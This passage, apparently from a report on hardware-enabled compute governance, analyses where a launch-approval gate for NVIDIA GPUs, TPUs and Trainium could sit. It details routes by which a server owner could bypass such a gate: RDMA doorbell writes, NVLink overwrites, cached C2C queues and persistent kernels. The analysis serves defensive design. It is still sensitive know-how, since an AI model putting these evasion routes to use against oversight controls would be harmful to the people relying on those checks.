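NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* describes a direct path between a GPU and another PCIe device, such as a network card or storage adapter. RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's CPU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* gives network cards read and write access to GPU memory. NVIDIA also describes a related feature for storage, in which the CPU sets up the transfer but a DMA engine in the drive or network card moves the data.

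A program could load kernels from a drive into GPU memory without passing them through the CPU. A gate that hashed only what the CPU sent would miss those kernels.

An owner might also try to launch work from a second server. That server could use RDMA to write the pushbuffer, the GPFIFO entry and GP_PUT into GPU memory. It would then need to write a channel number to the doorbell's address. PCIe treats this as an ordinary memory write, but NVIDIA describes RDMA access only for GPU memory, so whether a GPU accepts a doorbell write from a network card would need to be tested.

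In many servers, a PCIe switch connects the GPUs, the network cards and the CPU. Traffic from a network card can go through the switch directly to the GPU, so a gate between the CPU and the switch would not receive it. Access-control settings determine the route, and NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells administrators to choose them with a Linux startup parameter, which the server's owner controls. A gate between the switch and the GPU would receive the traffic under any settings.

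That position also covers transfers that start on a remote GPU. NVIDIA now lets kernels perform network operations themselves, so a kernel on one server can send data to a GPU on another without the sending server's CPU issuing each transfer. The data still has to enter the receiving GPU over PCIe.

### NVLink between GPUs

NVLink traffic bypasses PCIe. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, NVLink connects 72 GPUs so that each can exchange data with any other. A kernel or copy engine on one GPU can write to memory on another, which lets an owner try to overwrite an approved kernel from a neighbouring GPU.

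The gate guarding the target would not detect the write, so it could not cancel the kernel's approval. Marking the code read-only in the target's page tables would not help either, because the neighbour reaches that memory through its own page tables. The neighbour's gate would have to block any mapping that made the code writable, and to do that it would need the code's location.

In a small server, one gate could track where every GPU's code, queues and page tables are in memory. An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, so gates in different trays would have to coordinate. A simpler rule would be to reserve a fixed region of each GPU's memory for code, queues and page tables, and forbid other GPUs from mapping it. The gates would then not need to exchange updates whenever a program loaded a kernel.

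NVIDIA does not appear to have documented whether a doorbell write can cross NVLink. If it can, a kernel on one GPU could start work on another without any traffic on the host link, so the gates would also have to block mappings of the doorbell.

### When the CPU and GPU share memory

NVIDIA's Grace CPU and its successor, Vera, connect to GPUs over NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip). This link is cache-coherent, which means each processor can cache data from the other's memory and the hardware keeps the copies consistent. NVIDIA says that threads on either processor can access both memories directly.

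Little of the traffic between host and GPU depends on PCIe in Grace Hopper, which combines a Grace CPU with an H100-class GPU. Linux still lists the GPU as a PCI device, but Agrawal (2024), in *vfio/nvgrace-gpu*, explains that once C2C has started at boot, the CPU reaches GPU memory through C2C instead of BAR1 and can treat that memory like ordinary RAM. BAR0 remains, and Agrawal does not specify which wires carry its traffic, but calls the whole device the operating system's representation of the C2C link, so doorbell writes probably cross C2C too.

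Grace Blackwell, the next generation, has a usable BAR1 again, which Agrawal attributes to GPUDirect RDMA. The network card can write to GPU memory over PCIe while the CPU uses C2C, so a gate would have to cover both links.

Coherence also changes what a launch looks like on the link. When the driver on the A40 server adds an entry to a GPFIFO ring in GPU memory, an 8-byte write crosses PCIe. On a coherent link, the CPU can keep the change in its cache until the GPU requests that part of memory or the CPU needs the cache space. The gate would then receive a block of memory containing the entry, possibly long after the driver wrote it and in a different order from other writes. The driver could avoid this by marking its queues as uncached, but an owner who writes commands by hand could choose cached or uncached queues.

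Tests by Bagchi, Srivastava and colleagues in *Consistency and Coherence of the NVIDIA Grace-Hopper Superchip* (2026) indicate that the hardware keeps the copies consistent by using a directory to track which processor has a copy of each block. When one processor writes to a block, the other has to discard its copy and fetch the new version.

This makes it harder to stop the owner from changing commands after a check. On PCIe, the gate can answer the GPU's read with its own stored copy. On C2C, it would also have to handle the messages that tell each processor to discard data, without breaking coherence for everything else. The C2C protocol is proprietary, and Bagchi and colleagues could conclude only that it behaves like CHI, a published design from the chip company Arm.

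The gate would also have to restrict features that are the main reason for having a coherent link:

- The CPU can overwrite approved code with an ordinary store instruction. On PCIe, the gate could close the host's window onto GPU memory and leave programs to use the copy engines. Doing the same on C2C would take away direct access to shared memory.
- A Grace Hopper program can let the GPU use any memory it has allocated in the normal way, because the GPU can follow the CPU's page tables. A gate would probably have to forbid that setting.
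- If the GPU will also run code from CPU memory, an owner could leave a kernel there and change it after the check. The gate would have to insist that all code be in protected GPU memory.

The CPU can also give work to a kernel that is already running. Bagchi and colleagues ran 1,960 variants of a test in which one processor writes a value and then sets a flag, and the other reads the flag and then the value. They found that the hardware preserved the order the two processors' rules require. A persistent kernel could use this pattern to collect tasks from the CPU without a doorbell write.

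A C2C link has no slot for an extra device. NVIDIA connects one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs on a single board. Adding a gate would mean redesigning the board and implementing NVIDIA's protocol.

Firmware could perhaps switch C2C off and send the CPU's traffic over PCIe instead. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed* reports that the GB300, a newer version of Grace Blackwell, has PCIe connections from the network card to both the Grace CPU and the GPU. But the bandwidth between the CPU and the GPU would fall from 900 to at most 128 GB per second. The software would also need changes, because the Linux code that Agrawal proposed for passing a Grace Blackwell GPU to a virtual machine rejects the GPU if C2C is not ready.

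### What data centres are installing in 2026

NVIDIA's largest systems use C2C. NVIDIA says the Blackwell version of NVL72 is used in many of today's largest AI deployments. Each NVL72 rack contains 36 Grace CPUs, one for every two GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the second half of 2026 as the launch date for the next version, which also uses C2C.

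NVIDIA still offers systems with PCIe hosts. The eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 comes with either Vera CPUs or x86 CPUs, the type that Intel and AMD make, and RTX PRO servers connect their GPUs through PCIe slots. There appears to be no public count of how many GPUs installed in 2026 use each kind of host. A gate limited to PCIe would still miss the CPU's main route to the GPU in NVIDIA's flagship racks, the systems that a rule on frontier AI would most need to cover.

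### How much traffic each position carries

The H100 bandwidths in the flexHEG report are now two generations old. The newer figures below come from NVIDIA, except for Blackwell's memory bandwidth, which is inferred from the statement that Rubin's is nearly three times as high:

| Connection | H100 generation | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 3 TB/s | About 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
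| NVLink between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| NVLink-C2C to the CPU | 900 GB/s (Grace Hopper) | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 256 GB/s |

The link figures are totals for both directions. A gate running at 250 MHz would have to handle, in each direction, 256 bytes per clock cycle on an H100's PCIe link, 1,800 on C2C with Blackwell, and 3,600 on C2C with Rubin.

PCIe bandwidth has grown the least, which makes that link easier to gate. However, this is partly because NVIDIA has moved traffic between its CPUs and GPUs to other links.

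### Why a network card misses local launches

A network card is an attractive place for the checks because data centres can replace it. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon substitutes its own cards in its NVL72 systems, and that Amazon's Nitro cards already separate virtual machines from one another.

A card normally receives only the packets addressed to it. When the local CPU rings the GPU's doorbell, the packet is addressed to the GPU, so the PCIe hardware sends it there without involving the card. The card could use DMA to read the queues in GPU memory, but reading them does not block a launch, so the GPU might start the work before the card had finished.

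NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card may be an exception because it contains a PCIe switch, which NVIDIA uses in RTX PRO servers in place of separate switches. The circuit board shown in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MGX PCIe Switch Board with ConnectX-8* has cable connections to the host and two GPU slots for each ConnectX-8. Launches from the CPU to those GPUs should therefore pass through the card's chip, even though they don't use the network.

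The card's software may not be able to inspect PCIe packets that pass through the chip on their way from the CPU to a GPU. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes a programmable processor for network packets and 16 small processor cores that run algorithms for managing network traffic. It does not describe any way for them to read or hold these PCIe packets. NVIDIA would have to confirm that the hardware allows this, or add the capability to a later card.

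The exception does not apply to Grace Blackwell. The GB300 also uses ConnectX-8's switch, but its CPU has C2C as well. On some Grace Blackwell systems, the card presents two PCIe connections, according to NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27*. One leads to the CPU and the other directly to the GPU, so network data can travel at 800 gigabits per second without passing through the slower CPU port. In Vera Rubin racks, the newer ConnectX-9 cards attach to the CPU.

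### Where a gate could go

Petrie and Aarne list several places for an interlock. For controlling launches, the main options compare as follows:

| Place | Launches it could control | Who could build it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe bridge next to the GPU | Those from the CPU or network, if there is no C2C link | A third party that can decode the commands | C2C and NVLink bypass it |
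| Replacement network card | Usually none from the local CPU | A third party, or NVIDIA for a card with a built-in switch | Local launches do not normally reach it |
| Chiplet in the GPU's package | All those from outside, if every external link passes through it | The chip's maker | It has to keep up with NVLink and C2C, and misses work the GPU starts itself |
| Block on the GPU die | All of them, if it sits in front of the compute engine | The chip's maker | It takes years to deploy and is harder to audit |

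A chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others, could do the checking at the package's edge without needing a slot on the board. It would still have to decode commands and track memory from outside the GPU, and in confidential computing mode it would need keys to read the commands.

Checking launches would be much easier with a hardware block in front of the compute engine, because launches from PCIe, C2C, NVLink or another kernel all have to reach that engine before they run. By then the GPU has decrypted the commands and resolved any values stored in its own memory. The block could check the final launch descriptor, including for kernels that other kernels start. It would still need a way to identify the code and keep it from changing. For a persistent kernel, it could check only the initial launch.

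Petrie and Aarne add that attackers would find it harder to alter signals inside a chip, or to divert chips from the factory before the gate is installed. They suggest giving the guarantee processor its own block with a published design so that outsiders could audit it.

They also mention placing an interlock in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. It could take snapshots of code and data, but it would not receive doorbell writes, and it would have to handle more traffic than an interlock on NVLink or PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. A gate that only reads traffic would need less, but it would still need the most for memory and the least for PCIe.

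The main drawback of building the gate into the chip is how long it would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. The new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If the makers started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

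Vera systems may have a faster option: leaving the link as it is and controlling the software at the CPU end. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as a feature of Vera but not of Grace. Confidential computing would allow the compromise between ccAI and HETEE, a protected virtual machine running approved software, with the same reliance on the CPU's protections.

### Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium

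Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium chips usually receive larger units of work than an NVIDIA GPU in eager mode. In Google's software, a developer can mark a whole function, such as one training step, for the XLA compiler to turn into a single program. The host loads this program onto the TPU and then runs it with particular inputs. AWS's Neuron compiler similarly produces a NEFF file of instructions for the chip's engines. The Neuron runtime loads the file before the first run and can reuse it many times.

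Whole-program loading would make admission easier. The approver could examine a complete training step, including the order of its operations, and sign one file. Handwritten kernels become part of the compiled program, so the same signature would cover them. The gate would decide once, when the program loaded, and then do a quick check at each run, much as with a CUDA graph. Whole-program loading also suits Petrie and Aarne's static declaration.

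The gate would still have to recognise the program on the link, protect it in the chip's memory, and match each request to the right program. Neither company appears to publish enough about its command formats for an outsider to build such a gate from documentation alone. A change in batch size or compiler version can produce a new program that needs approval. Both kinds of chip also have fast links to neighbouring chips, so the approver would have to determine whether those links can modify a loaded program.

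Programs can also be small. JAX, the framework Google uses to train its models, runs each operation outside a compiled function as a separate program. Approving these programs would allow composition attacks, so the approver would have to sign complete steps and refuse general-purpose pieces. That would make interactive research on these chips as difficult as it would be on a GPU.
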